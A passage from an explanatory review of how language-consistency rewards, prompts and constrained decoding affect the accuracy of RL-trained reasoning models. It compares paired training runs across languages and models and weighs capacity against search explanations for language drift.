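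DeepSeek also replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning, which had combined these abilities in one model, with on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to them. If a mathematics specialist assigns a high probability to continuing a Chinese trace in Chinese, the final model can learn to do the same without receiving any language reward itself. To measure how much the language reward reduces accuracy in such a model, DeepSeek would have to train the specialists both with and without the reward, then repeat the distillation with each set.

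## Training with the reward on and off

DeepSeek's 7B model drifted only mildly without the language reward. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Cross-lingual Collapse* with a model that abandons the prompt's language almost completely. The Ukrainian experiment comes from this study, which they later revised and retitled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*.

The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a standard set of English grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The revised version of the paper covers five languages. Each run used GRPO to train one small model on one language, with a reward for correct answers. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and, in the revised version, OLMo-2-1B. The table gives results on the translated GSM8K test, with the change from before training in brackets.

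| Language | Model | Accuracy (%) | Target word ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | OLMo | 59.8 (+34.3) | 0.3 (−75.5) |
| Chinese | Llama | 69.4 (+7.4) | 94.1 (−1.4) |
| Chinese | Qwen | 63.4 (+1.3) | 92.9 (+0.6) |
| Korean | OLMo | 46.5 (+39.9) | 14.3 (−79.4) |
| Korean | Llama | 61.3 (+14.5) | 82.4 (−8.1) |
| Korean | Qwen | 42.2 (+3.5) | 94.3 (−2.4) |
| Ukrainian | OLMo | 45.2 (+37.8) | 0.3 (−75.5) |
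| Ukrainian | Llama | 70.9 (+17.1) | 0.3 (−97.6) |
| Ukrainian | Qwen | 39.7 (+4.9) | 99.3 (+0.5) |

How far a model drifts from a language seems to depend at least as much on the base model as on the language. Park and colleagues conclude that a model drifts more readily from a language the less of it there was in its training text. The Llama results fit this, with almost no drift in Chinese, some in Korean and near-total drift in Ukrainian. The Qwen and OLMo results don't, because Qwen kept writing Ukrainian and OLMo drifted even from Chinese. Larger versions behaved much the same way. OLMo-2-7B ended with under 1% of its words in Chinese or Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 90% in both.

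### How English spreads during training

One of the study's examples is a Korean problem about the combined ages of Vigo and his younger brother. Qwen solves it in Korean in one rollout and in English in another. Both rollouts reach 32 and earn the full reward.

The shift comes from groups in which English rollouts are correct more often. Suppose GRPO samples six rollouts in Korean and two in English, and two of the Korean rollouts and both English ones are correct. Half the group is correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The English rollouts average +1 and the Korean ones −0.33, so the update makes English more likely.

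In the Ukrainian run, most of the switch to English happened between steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. The model answered a sample question incorrectly in Ukrainian at step 100 and correctly in English at step 200.

A large advantage for English isn't enough to start this process. Before training, Qwen solved about 74% of GSM8K problems in English and 35% in Ukrainian, a gap of 39 points. Llama's gap was 26 points, yet Llama switched to English and Qwen didn't. A likely reason is that Qwen almost never sampled English, since about 99% of its words were already Ukrainian. Llama may have sampled it more often, but the study gives Llama's starting share of Ukrainian words as 98% in one place and about 83% in another. If the lower figure is right, Llama had far more English for GRPO to reinforce.

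To find where the extra accuracy came from, Park and colleagues also gave OLMo-2-7B each test problem in both English and Chinese. Before training on Chinese problems, the model solved 46.4% of them in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. Most of the gain therefore came on the kind of problem it could already solve when asked in English. It had learned to answer Chinese questions with English reasoning, as the capacity explanation would predict.

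Qwen's Korean runs drifted more when Park and colleagues added harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo to GSM8K. The effect was larger on MATH500, where the final Korean ratio was 2.1% instead of 86.5% and accuracy was 46.7% instead of 27.1%.

They also fine-tuned the same model on Korean translations of worked solutions to both sets of problems. The fine-tuned model wrote about 95% of its words in Korean on MATH500, but its accuracy was only 30.9%. The 16-point difference from the GRPO model can't be attributed to staying in Korean alone, because the training methods also differ, but it suggests that staying in Korean could reduce accuracy more on hard problems than on the grade-school ones used for the paired runs.

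### The paired runs

For the main comparison, Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems with and without a language-consistency reward. The reward was the added form with half of DeepSeek's weight:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \times \text{target word ratio}$$

They also tried two variants. The threshold reward gives a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words. Rollout filtering keeps the reward unchanged, but discards any rollout in which at least half the words are English and samples a replacement.

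| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) | English words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.9 | 0.3 | 96.8 |
| Proportion reward | 62.5 | 81.6 | 16.4 |
| Threshold reward | 62.1 | 85.0 | 11.9 |
| Rollout filtering | 63.8 | 88.0 | 13.0 |

The proportion reward lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Training without it raised accuracy by 17.1 points from about 54%, so the reward removed roughly half of the gain. The first version of the paper says the reward removes at most about 30% of the gain, which doesn't match these figures.

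Filtering adds no language term, so it avoids the language-only updates that could interfere with learning to solve problems, but it still lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Most of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from keeping the model from using English, regardless of the method.

This pair gives little support to the search explanation. The unrestricted model wrote almost entirely in English rather than combining languages, so the comparison is close to one between English and Ukrainian reasoning. The restricted models mixed languages more, with 12% to 16% English words. Some of this mixing was probably harmless. When Park and colleagues read traces that were still in the target language, the English was mainly headings such as "Step 1", technical terms and abbreviations.

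The same comparison in Korean showed the same pattern, but the Korean ratio was steadier and the accuracy gain was smaller. The first version's abstract reports that the reward lowered accuracy by almost 5 to 10 points. If that range covers both languages, the Korean run may have lost about 5 points of accuracy, even though its Korean ratio had fallen by only 8 points without the reward.

Park and colleagues found that the reward barely reduced accuracy on the Korean part of Global MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 31.5% without the reward and 31.0% with it, and there had been little drift to prevent. This fits the idea that the reward lowers accuracy by making models give up English. But the test is weak evidence, because guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options, so the model was barely above chance and had little accuracy to lose.

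### Keeping Ukrainian without a reward

Lowering the sampling temperature or top-p also limits drift. Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Both changes kept the Llama model in Ukrainian, but its score fell by about 5 to 12 points.

The smallest of these losses, 5.3 points at a temperature of 0.8, is less than the 8.4 points lost with the language reward, and the Ukrainian ratio is almost the same. Even this loss may not all come from language, because lower temperatures also reduce the variety of solutions the model tries. Single runs three points apart are too little evidence to prefer temperature to the reward, but they suggest that a model can keep using Ukrainian while losing fewer than 8.4 points.

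Training on a mix of four languages did not reduce the accuracy loss, which was 7.4 points on GSM8K and 14.4 on MATH500. The larger loss on MATH500 again suggests that the model benefits most from English on harder problems.

### Replications on harder mathematics

Two other groups did similar pairs of training runs with a reward modelled on Mistral's, in which the language bonus is about a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Both groups used French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and first fine-tuned the models on traces in those languages.

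Wang and colleagues tested on MMATH, a set of 374 problems that includes competition mathematics in ten languages, and on the mathematics questions from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when training included the language reward.

| Prompt language | Zhang 7B, MMATH | Wang 4B, MMATH | Wang 8B, MMATH | Wang 4B, MMLU-ProX | Wang 8B, MMLU-ProX |
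|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −7.8 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| Portuguese | −5.3 | −7.0 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |
| Japanese | −19.1 | −5.1 | −9.4 | −8.8 | −5.3 |
| Korean | +1.7 | −10.3 | −10.7 | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Thai | −15.9 | −3.7 | −10.1 | −8.2 | −4.8 |
| English | −1.6 | – | −6.3 | – | −2.5 |

The only accuracy gain is for Zhang's 7B model in Korean, which is also the only one of the five languages where the reward failed to make the model answer in the prompt's language. Without the reward, the model gave no response entirely in the prompt's language for any of the five. With it, over 90% of responses were consistent for French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai prompts, but still none were for Korean prompts.

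This contrast mostly holds for the languages outside the training set. Spanish and Vietnamese responses switched to the prompt's language, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points in Spanish and 13.3 in Vietnamese. Arabic responses stayed almost entirely inconsistent, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Chinese responses were already 86% consistent without the reward, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Across all ten languages, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points in the six that switched and 1.2 in the four that changed little.

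The Korean exception probably arose because the fine-tuned model rarely produced Korean traces, so the bonus had few to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, only 0.6% of its responses to Korean prompts were fully in Korean, compared with 4% for Thai and 14% for Japanese.

### Does the cost grow with the drift prevented?

These results support the idea that rewards that prevent more drift tend to reduce accuracy more. Accuracy usually changed little when a reward left the language of the traces unchanged, but it usually fell by several points when the reward brought a model back from English.

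The amount of drift prevented doesn't predict the size of the accuracy loss. In Zhang's 7B model, the reward raised French consistency from 0 to 99.5% and Japanese from 0 to 91.2%, yet Japanese lost more than twice as much accuracy. In Park's study, the reward restored about 81 points of the Ukrainian word ratio and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, which is close to the French loss. The model's ability to reason in the target language probably matters more than how far it would have drifted, which again favours the capacity explanation.

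The English results from Wang and colleagues are harder to explain. Their 8B model lost 6.3 points on English MMATH problems, even though a model that tends to drift into English should rarely drift out of it. The average loss in the other five languages was 8.2 points, only about 2 more. On MMLU-ProX, the losses were 2.5 points in English and 4.1 elsewhere.

One possible reason is that the reward divided the model's practice among several languages. Without it, the model wrote most of its reasoning in English even when the questions were in Thai or French, so nearly every training problem also trained its English reasoning. Another possibility is that the reward interfered with learning in general. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that would distinguish between these explanations. In either case, much of the accuracy loss on this benchmark isn't specific to reasoning in a weaker language.

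Zhang's 1.5B model is a more direct exception. With or without the same small bonus, none of its responses in the five training languages were consistent, so the bonus prevented no drift. Average accuracy still fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Korean accuracy fell most, by 6.4 points, even though the model had produced no consistent Korean responses before reinforcement learning began.

If no rollout in a group earns the language bonus, the bonus can't change that group's advantages. So the reward could have affected this run only early on, mainly through French and Portuguese, where about half the responses were consistent at the start. Some of the 3.2-point loss may come from that period, but ordinary variation between training runs seems at least as likely a cause. If so, differences of about three points in these experiments are weak evidence of an effect.

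### A stricter reward

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with a much harsher reward. A response scores −1 if a language detector finds any language other than the prompt's in the trace or the answer, or if the format is wrong. Otherwise it scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so given a Thai prompt, a correct solution in English scores lower than a wrong one in Thai.

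A group of four traces might contain one correct and one wrong trace in the target language, and one of each that mixes languages. Their rewards would be 1, 0, −1 and −1. After normalisation, the correct target-language trace would have an advantage of +1.51 and the wrong one +0.30, while both mixed traces would have −0.90. GRPO would therefore reinforce the wrong target-language trace and discourage the correct mixed one. DeepSeek's formula didn't do this for the moderate mixing considered earlier.

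This reward worked where the small bonus had failed. Consistency in the five training languages rose from 0 to 99.2%, but average accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 50.0% for training on correctness alone. That 18.3-point loss is the largest average loss in these comparisons. It's unclear whether the harsh formula is to blame. The small bonus lost 3.2 points, but it never got this model to reason in the target languages, so its result doesn't show how much accuracy a gentler reward would have lost if it had worked.

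The result also counts against a claim by Park and colleagues that drift is largely irreversible. Their evidence is that the Korean ratio fell steeply during a second round of GRPO on a distilled DeepSeek model with Korean problems. They don't describe using a language reward in that run, and without one, GRPO didn't reward a return to Korean. Zhang and colleagues also started from distilled DeepSeek models, and their strict reward restored almost complete consistency. The language of the traces can evidently be recovered, though it is harder to do this without losing accuracy.

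### How far to trust the pairs

All the paired runs use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the accuracy loss shows no clear trend with size in that range. Between Wang's 4B and 8B models, the average loss rose from 6.1 to 8.2 points on MMATH but fell from 6.8 to 4.1 on MMLU-ProX. Extrapolating from these results to a model the size of R1 would be guesswork.

Park and colleagues scored their translations automatically, redid the poor ones and checked that the translations kept every number. Some errors probably remain, but both models in a pair read the same questions, so a mistranslation should usually hurt both. Translation errors could distort comparisons between languages much more than comparisons within a pair, for instance if the Thai translations were worse than the French ones.

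The lack of repeated runs is more serious. Park and colleagues report neither multiple random seeds nor error bars. If they used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the 8.4-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points from question sampling, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty. The two rewards and the filter, each with its own training run, all scored within two points of one another, which is reassuring. The 0.5-point Korean difference has no comparable support and could easily be zero or a few points in either direction.

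Many studies that reward reasoning in the prompt's language don't train a comparison model without that reward. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model that reached 79.2% on Swahili word problems. Their reward included a score for how closely the model's reasoning matched a Swahili reference solution. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this reward with one for accuracy alone and that each result comes from one run. Rewarding Swahili reasoning may therefore have lowered accuracy by several points or not at all. They also report that in an earlier experiment by Jaedong Hwang and colleagues, training with a language reward kept responses in Swahili while accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%. That training combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the reward caused the drop.

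All of these results are for mathematics, except the Global MMLU-Lite test. For coding, the only published comparison with the reward on and off appears to be DeepSeek's, which found a slight loss. It is therefore unclear whether the reward reduces accuracy more in coding than in mathematics or whether that one result was noise.

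## Rewarding English reasoning against rewarding the prompt's language

Researchers have compared training with and without a language-consistency reward for only a few models and languages. *GRPO Beyond English*, an August 2026 study by Apple researchers, covers many more, but it compares rewarding reasoning in English with rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language and has no baseline run without a language reward.

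The gap between these two rewards approximates the accuracy lost by adding a language-consistency reward, but how closely depends on what the model would do without any language reward. If it would drift entirely into English, as Llama did with Ukrainian, it should end up much like the English-rewarded model, and the gap should be close to the loss. If it would keep to the prompt's language anyway, as Qwen mostly did on Korean grade-school problems, the language-consistency reward would change little, and the gap would overstate the loss. If it would gain from mixing languages, it might beat both rewarded models, and the gap would understate the loss.

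### The experiment

The nine models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, are three Qwen3 base models, three post-trained Qwen3 models of the same sizes, SmolLM3-3B, and two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. The researchers trained each model separately on problems in each of 11 languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali), and once on an even mix of all 11.

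The problems came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate puzzles such as equations, mazes and small sudokus in 14 languages. The researchers used 62 types of puzzle for training and kept 30 for testing. Each type started at its easiest level and became harder when the model got more than 70% of its last 32 attempts right. It could become easier when the model got less than 10% right. These adjustments make groups with both right and wrong answers more likely.

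Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 256,000 rollouts in all. Only correct answers could earn the language bonus. Besides puzzles, the researchers tested the models on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school problems, and on PolyMath, which has four levels of difficulty. They call MGSM and the lowest PolyMath level Easy Math, and the other three PolyMath levels Hard Math.

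Both rewards mostly controlled the reasoning language. On prompts in the training language, models rewarded for English reasoned in English in 90.7% of rollouts, and models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9%.

### Which models the averages cover

Since GRPO can't reinforce a language that a model never samples, the researchers used the prompt-language reward only where a model already wrote at least 2.5% of its traces in that language. The Qwen3 base models and the Gemma models met this condition in all ten non-English languages. SmolLM3 and the two smaller post-trained Qwen3 models met it only in Chinese, and the post-trained Qwen3-8B met it only in Chinese, German and Russian.

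As a result, the study's average gaps come from five models and leave out the post-trained Qwen3 models, which are closer to the reasoning models people use. The few available pairs for Qwen3-8B show no clear pattern. On tasks outside the training set, accuracy with the English reward was 5.2 points higher in German and 2.5 points higher in Russian, but 1.0 point lower in Chinese. The model still sometimes used these languages, so it probably reasons better in them than in a language like Bengali. To make it reason in Bengali, a developer would first have to fine-tune it on Bengali traces, and the accuracy loss could well be larger. The averages therefore probably understate the gap for models that already reason mostly in English.

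The researchers also left out eight of the 50 pairs from these five models because the English reward had failed to produce English reasoning. In the oddest case, gemma-3-1b-it went from reasoning in English on 78% of Chinese prompts to reasoning in Chinese on 80% of them under the English reward. Leaving these pairs out is reasonable because both models in each pair reason in the same language. Including them lowers the average gap from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

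The English reward got gemma-3-1b-it to reason in English for four training languages but failed for six others. For the four, it beat the prompt-language reward by 4.7 to 5.2 points on tasks outside the training set, averaged over 11 test languages. For the six, the average difference was only 0.9 points. So the advantage seems to come from reasoning in English, not from some other effect of the reward.

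The same six pairs also suggest how noisy the results are. Their differences ranged from −2.5 to +4.4 points, even though both models in each pair reasoned mostly in the same language. The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so a four-point difference between two runs of this model could be chance. Qwen3-4B-Base looks steadier, since its two failed pairs differed by only 0.2 and 0.6 points.

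### The gap by language

On the languages used in training, rewarding English reasoning beat rewarding the prompt's language by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The lead was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

The study's appendix shows how uneven this pattern is. The table gives the English reward's lead, in percentage points, on tests in the training language. The underlying scores give equal weight to Easy Math, Hard Math and the puzzle types kept for testing. A dash marks a pair in which the English reward failed.

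| Language | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | – | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| German | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| French | 1.6 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Japanese | – | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Thai | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Bengali | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| Telugu | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead averages 5.9 points in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, compared with 2.1 in the first six languages. For gemma-3-4b-it, the averages are 8.0 and 1.5. The two groups differ much less for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose lead in Swahili is among its smallest.

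Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's Swahili score by only 13.7 points with Swahili reasoning and 15.3 with English reasoning, compared with about 25 to 34 points in the other languages, so the small gap doesn't mean that the model reasons well in Swahili. It probably misread many of the questions, and reasoning in English can't make up for that. The gap may therefore be largest in languages that a model can read but not reason in well.

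Other results from the study also suggest that understanding the question matters. With English rewards, training on Swahili puzzles raised Swahili scores on the same types of puzzle by 32.2 points, averaged over all nine models. Training on Telugu, the next-best language, raised them by 20.5. On French tests, training on French beat training on Spanish by only 1.0 point. The models reasoned mostly in English regardless of training language, so much of the extra gain in Swahili probably came from learning to understand Swahili questions.

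When the test was in a language outside training, the English reward's average lead grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points. Part of the increase may come from models reasoning in a language they hadn't practised. In single-language runs, models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language used the training language in 51.0% of these rollouts, the new prompt's language in 35.0% and English in 9.0%.

Training on all 11 languages avoids this problem, and the English reward still led. Its lead on the broader set of tasks outside training was between 2.4 and 3.2 points for each of the five models. *GRPO Beyond English* also mentions a 6.6-point lead under multilingual training. That figure appears to be for gemma-3-1b-it on Easy Math rather than an average over models, because it follows a discussion of that model and task and fits the model's results in the appendix.

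### Losses that the averages hide

In a few cases, rewarding the prompt's language left a model worse than before training. After training on Bengali with this reward, gemma-3-4b-it lost 3.0 points in Bengali on tasks outside the training set, while the English reward raised its score by 9.4. After training on Swahili, gemma-3-1b-it lost 8.8 points on Easy Math in Spanish with the prompt-language reward and gained 13.2 with the English one. SmolLM3 scored lower on Hard Math after being trained to reason in Chinese. The English reward mostly prevented that loss but didn't improve the model much.

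The language alone doesn't predict these losses. The smaller Gemma model had no such collapse with Bengali, and the larger one had none with Swahili. The prompt-language reward doesn't seem to be the only cause either. When gemma-3-1b-it was trained on Bengali with the English reward, it kept reasoning mostly in Bengali and lost 18.3 points on Easy Math in English, compared with 2.5 points under the prompt-language reward. Each setting was run only once, so some of these collapses may be due to chance.

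The post-trained Qwen3 models had larger and more consistent losses on Hard Math, even with English rewards. Averaged over the 11 training languages, their scores in the language they were trained on fell by 12.0 points for the 1.7B model, 15.7 for the 4B and 14.1 for the 8B. Their Easy Math scores rose slightly, by 4.2, 1.0 and 0.9 points, so a developer who tested only grade-school problems would have missed the decline.

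Accuracy losses depended heavily on the language of the training prompts. The three models lost an average of 2.4, 4.2 and 3.9 points on Hard Math across all test languages after training on English prompts, and 23.0, 18.5 and 28.5 points after training on Telugu prompts. The reward favoured English in both cases, so a requirement to reason in Telugu can't explain the larger losses. The researchers used no penalty for departing from the original model. They suggest that one might reduce such losses but could also limit the gains from training.

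Rewarding the prompt's language made the Hard Math losses worse in some cases. After training on German, Qwen3-8B lost 22.7 points with the German reward and 12.7 with the English reward. Comparing the German-reasoning model only with its starting point would therefore overstate the effect of the German reward, since more than half of the loss also occurred with the English reward. The 10.0-point gap between the two rewards is still far larger than the study's 2.8-point average, and the equivalent gap for Russian was 9.0 points. On hard problems, rewarding the prompt's language instead of English may therefore reduce a post-trained model's accuracy much more than the average suggests.

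### Prompts and rewards in Chinese and German

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, did train models without any language constraint. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems translated into Chinese or German. In one version the reward depended only on correctness. In a second, they added a prompt telling the model to use the question's language, during both training and testing. In a third, they kept the prompt and added a language-consistency reward:

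$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

This reward weights language and correctness equally, as in DeepSeek's formula, and a wrong answer can still earn the language bonus. The test was MMath500, a translated version of MATH500, in six languages. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are averages over all the languages.

| Training | Responses in training language | Accuracy in training language | Average accuracy | Average pass@6 |
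|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, correctness only | 0.0 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| Chinese, with prompt | 99.6 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 75.4 |
| Chinese, with prompt and reward | 99.8 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 74.8 |
| German, correctness only | 0.0 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 78.2 |
| German, with prompt | 0.0 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 78.7 |
| German, with prompt and reward | 99.9 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 73.6 |

The prompt and reward together lowered average accuracy by 7.4 points after Chinese training and 9.4 points after German training. In Chinese, the prompt alone changed the reasoning language and lowered average accuracy by 7.6 points, and adding the reward made almost no difference. In German, the prompt alone changed neither the language of answers to German questions nor the accuracy of those answers. Accuracy fell only after the reward made the model reason in German.

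In both cases, accuracy fell when the reasoning language changed, whether the prompt or the reward changed it. Within a single run of the German-trained model with only the prompt, the share of responses to Chinese questions that were in Chinese rose from 4.8% to 52.4%, and accuracy on those questions fell from 61.4% to 56.0%. English questions are a control, since the models already answered them in English. The combination of prompt and reward lowered accuracy on them by only 0.4 points after either Chinese or German training.

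Huang and colleagues conclude that linguistic flexibility lets the model draw on more powerful multilingual reasoning, but their results fit a simpler account, in which the unconstrained models mostly switched to English. In their example, a German question about a bake sale, the unconstrained model writes its solution in English apart from a few German nouns, such as "Kekse" (cookies), and correctly calculates a profit of $78. The model trained with the consistency reward answers in German, misapplies the prices and gets $76. A single example proves little, but here the model reached the correct answer by using English, not by combining German and English methods.

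Their model trained only on English problems still answered 96.2% of German questions in German and 89.0% of Chinese questions in Chinese. Its accuracy was 50.9% in German and 53.7% in Chinese, compared with 49.3% and 56.2% for the models trained on German or Chinese with the prompt and reward. Training in the target language therefore brought at most a small accuracy gain over training in English.

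### Why the estimates differ

The losses Huang and colleagues measured are several times the 2.8-point average in *GRPO Beyond English*. The difference in comparison models is unlikely to explain much of this if Huang and colleagues' unconstrained models reasoned mainly in English. The choice of tests explains some of it, because the 2.8-point average includes puzzles that the models almost never solve under either reward, which pull the average towards zero. But even on math, the gap for Qwen3-4B-Base trained and tested in German was only 1.0 point on Easy Math and 3.2 on Hard Math, compared with the 11.4-point drop in German accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured.

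*GRPO Beyond English* suggests that sustained training in the reasoning language keeps the gap smaller than in earlier work, which controlled the language at test time and found larger drops. But the amount of training can't explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. A 2026 version of their paper reports three passes over about 45,000 problems per language, or 135,000 prompts, while the Apple study's runs used 32,000.

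Matching the difficulty of the training problems to the model's ability may matter more than the number of problems. The Apple study adjusted the difficulty as each model improved, while Huang and colleagues used a fixed set of problems. A model that reasons poorly in German may fail many of those problems on every attempt, so only the consistency reward drives the update. Such updates may have contributed to the accuracy loss in German, but they can't explain the loss in Chinese, which was just as large with the prompt and no language reward.

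The models' initial abilities are another likely reason. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Base scored 49.1% on MMath500 in English, 38.9% in Chinese and 16.3% in German. Some of the German deficit may reflect badly formatted answers instead of weak reasoning. Still, the later losses in the training language follow the same order, at 5.1 points in Chinese and 11.4 in German. If the Qwen3 base models are better at German, that would explain their smaller German gap.

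None of these runs separates the effects of the model, the training problems and the reward. Researchers would need to measure the gap at several points in the same run to test whether practice closes it. The final scores show only that long training doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### Evidence for the capacity explanation

In two of the three models in the table, the gaps are clearly larger for lower-resource languages. This pattern supports the capacity explanation, and the search explanation doesn't predict it. But both rewards in *GRPO Beyond English* discourage mixing languages, so the results don't show whether mixing would have helped.

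Measurement problems could produce a similar gradient, but the obvious ones don't explain the results well. Poor translations would again affect both models in a pair. The 16,384-token response limit could disadvantage reasoning in Bengali and Telugu, since tokenizers often split those scripts into many short pieces. But Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and has the largest gap for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Huang and colleagues' pass@6 scores also fit the capacity explanation, which predicts a smaller loss when the model gets more attempts. With six attempts per question, the loss from the prompt and reward shrank from 7.4 to 3.0 points after Chinese training and from 9.4 to 4.6 after German training. Six attempts are too few to tell whether the rest of the gap would also disappear or whether the model would still be unable to solve some problems in the required language.

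## Forcing one language on a trained model

Constrained decoding can directly test whether a model that already mixes languages depends on mixing to solve problems, which paired training runs can't show. Li and colleagues counted how often ten Qwen and DeepSeek models switched languages, then tried constrained decoding on QwQ-32B-Preview.

### Counting the switches

Li and colleagues' program removes the mathematics from a response, sorts the remaining text into Chinese and English, and counts a switch each time the language changes. The table shows the results for the Chinese version of MATH500. It omits DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose count they disregard because the model often rambled. On English prompts, none of the models listed mixed languages in more than 0.6% of responses.

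| Model | Responses with mixing (%) | Switches per response | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6 | 2.46 | 0.31 |
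| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

R1-Zero mixed languages in fewer responses than R1 but wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens outside Chinese (last column), and that share is closer to what DeepSeek's reward measures. Dividing the switches by the share of mixed responses gives about two switches per mixed response for R1-Zero and 16 for R1. R1-Zero apparently changed language rarely but for long stretches, while R1 often inserted a word or two. These results may therefore conflict less with DeepSeek's account of the two models than the first column suggests, even before allowing for the difference in decoding methods.

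The last column also weakens the claim that RLVR produces language mixing. By share of tokens, only QwQ-32B-Preview mixed more than the Qwen base model, which had no RLVR. DeepSeek trained the two distilled models only to imitate traces, yet they mixed languages in more than a fifth of their responses. A model can evidently learn to mix languages without any reinforcement learning of its own.

### Blocking English

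Li and colleagues keep a trace in Chinese with a mask that sets the probability of English tokens to zero, so the model writes the most probable token that remains. To allow mathematics, the program doesn't check for English inside brackets, and it doesn't treat single letters, function names such as "sin" or labels such as "ABC" as English.

QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of the MATH500 problems in Chinese when it was free to mix languages. With English blocked, its accuracy fell 5.6 points to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. Because the model always takes the most probable token, blocking English can change a response only if the model would otherwise have written some English. The whole loss should therefore fall on the roughly 387 responses that had mixed languages, lowering their accuracy by about 7 points.

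A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so question sampling is unlikely to explain the drop. But the p-value also suggests that the effect was erratic. If the test was two-sided and covered all 500 problems, about 80 answers must have changed, about 54 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. The mask would then have fixed more than half of the 47 problems the model had missed. Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with the merits of either language, because any forced change of wording can alter the rest of a long trace, as a second attempt would.

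On Gaokao Cloze, however, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination, Chinese-only decoding beat free decoding. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at these problems in Chinese than in English. When allowed to mix languages, it solved 87.7% of them from Chinese prompts and 84.3% from English ones. It still switched into English, which usually improves its accuracy but lowered it here.

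On MATH500, the model scored 92.6% on English prompts. Only about three of the 500 responses contained any Chinese, so this is in effect a score for reasoning in English alone. The mixed-language responses to Chinese prompts scored higher than Chinese alone and slightly lower than English alone. The gap between prompt languages was wider on AIME 2024, where the model scored 53.3% in English and 36.7% in Chinese, but this is a difference of only five problems out of 30.

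Mixing did not beat the better single language on either MATH500 or Gaokao Cloze. The capacity explanation predicts this pattern, because English should help a Chinese trace on problems the model handles better in English and hurt it on problems the model handles better in Chinese. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompts differ as well as the traces, and a 2-point lead on MATH500 could be chance. But the 5.6-point drop doesn't show that the model reasons better when it mixes languages than when it uses either one alone, since the comparison is only with the weaker language.

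### Restricting traces to a stronger script

A restriction can also push a model towards a language it handles well. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tried this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from the characters' statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate the puzzles from English into Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

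The mask filters tokens by script rather than by language, because English and French share many tokens while the Arabic and Latin scripts share none. It applies only to the reasoning trace. The model then writes its answer without the mask, usually in the language of the question.

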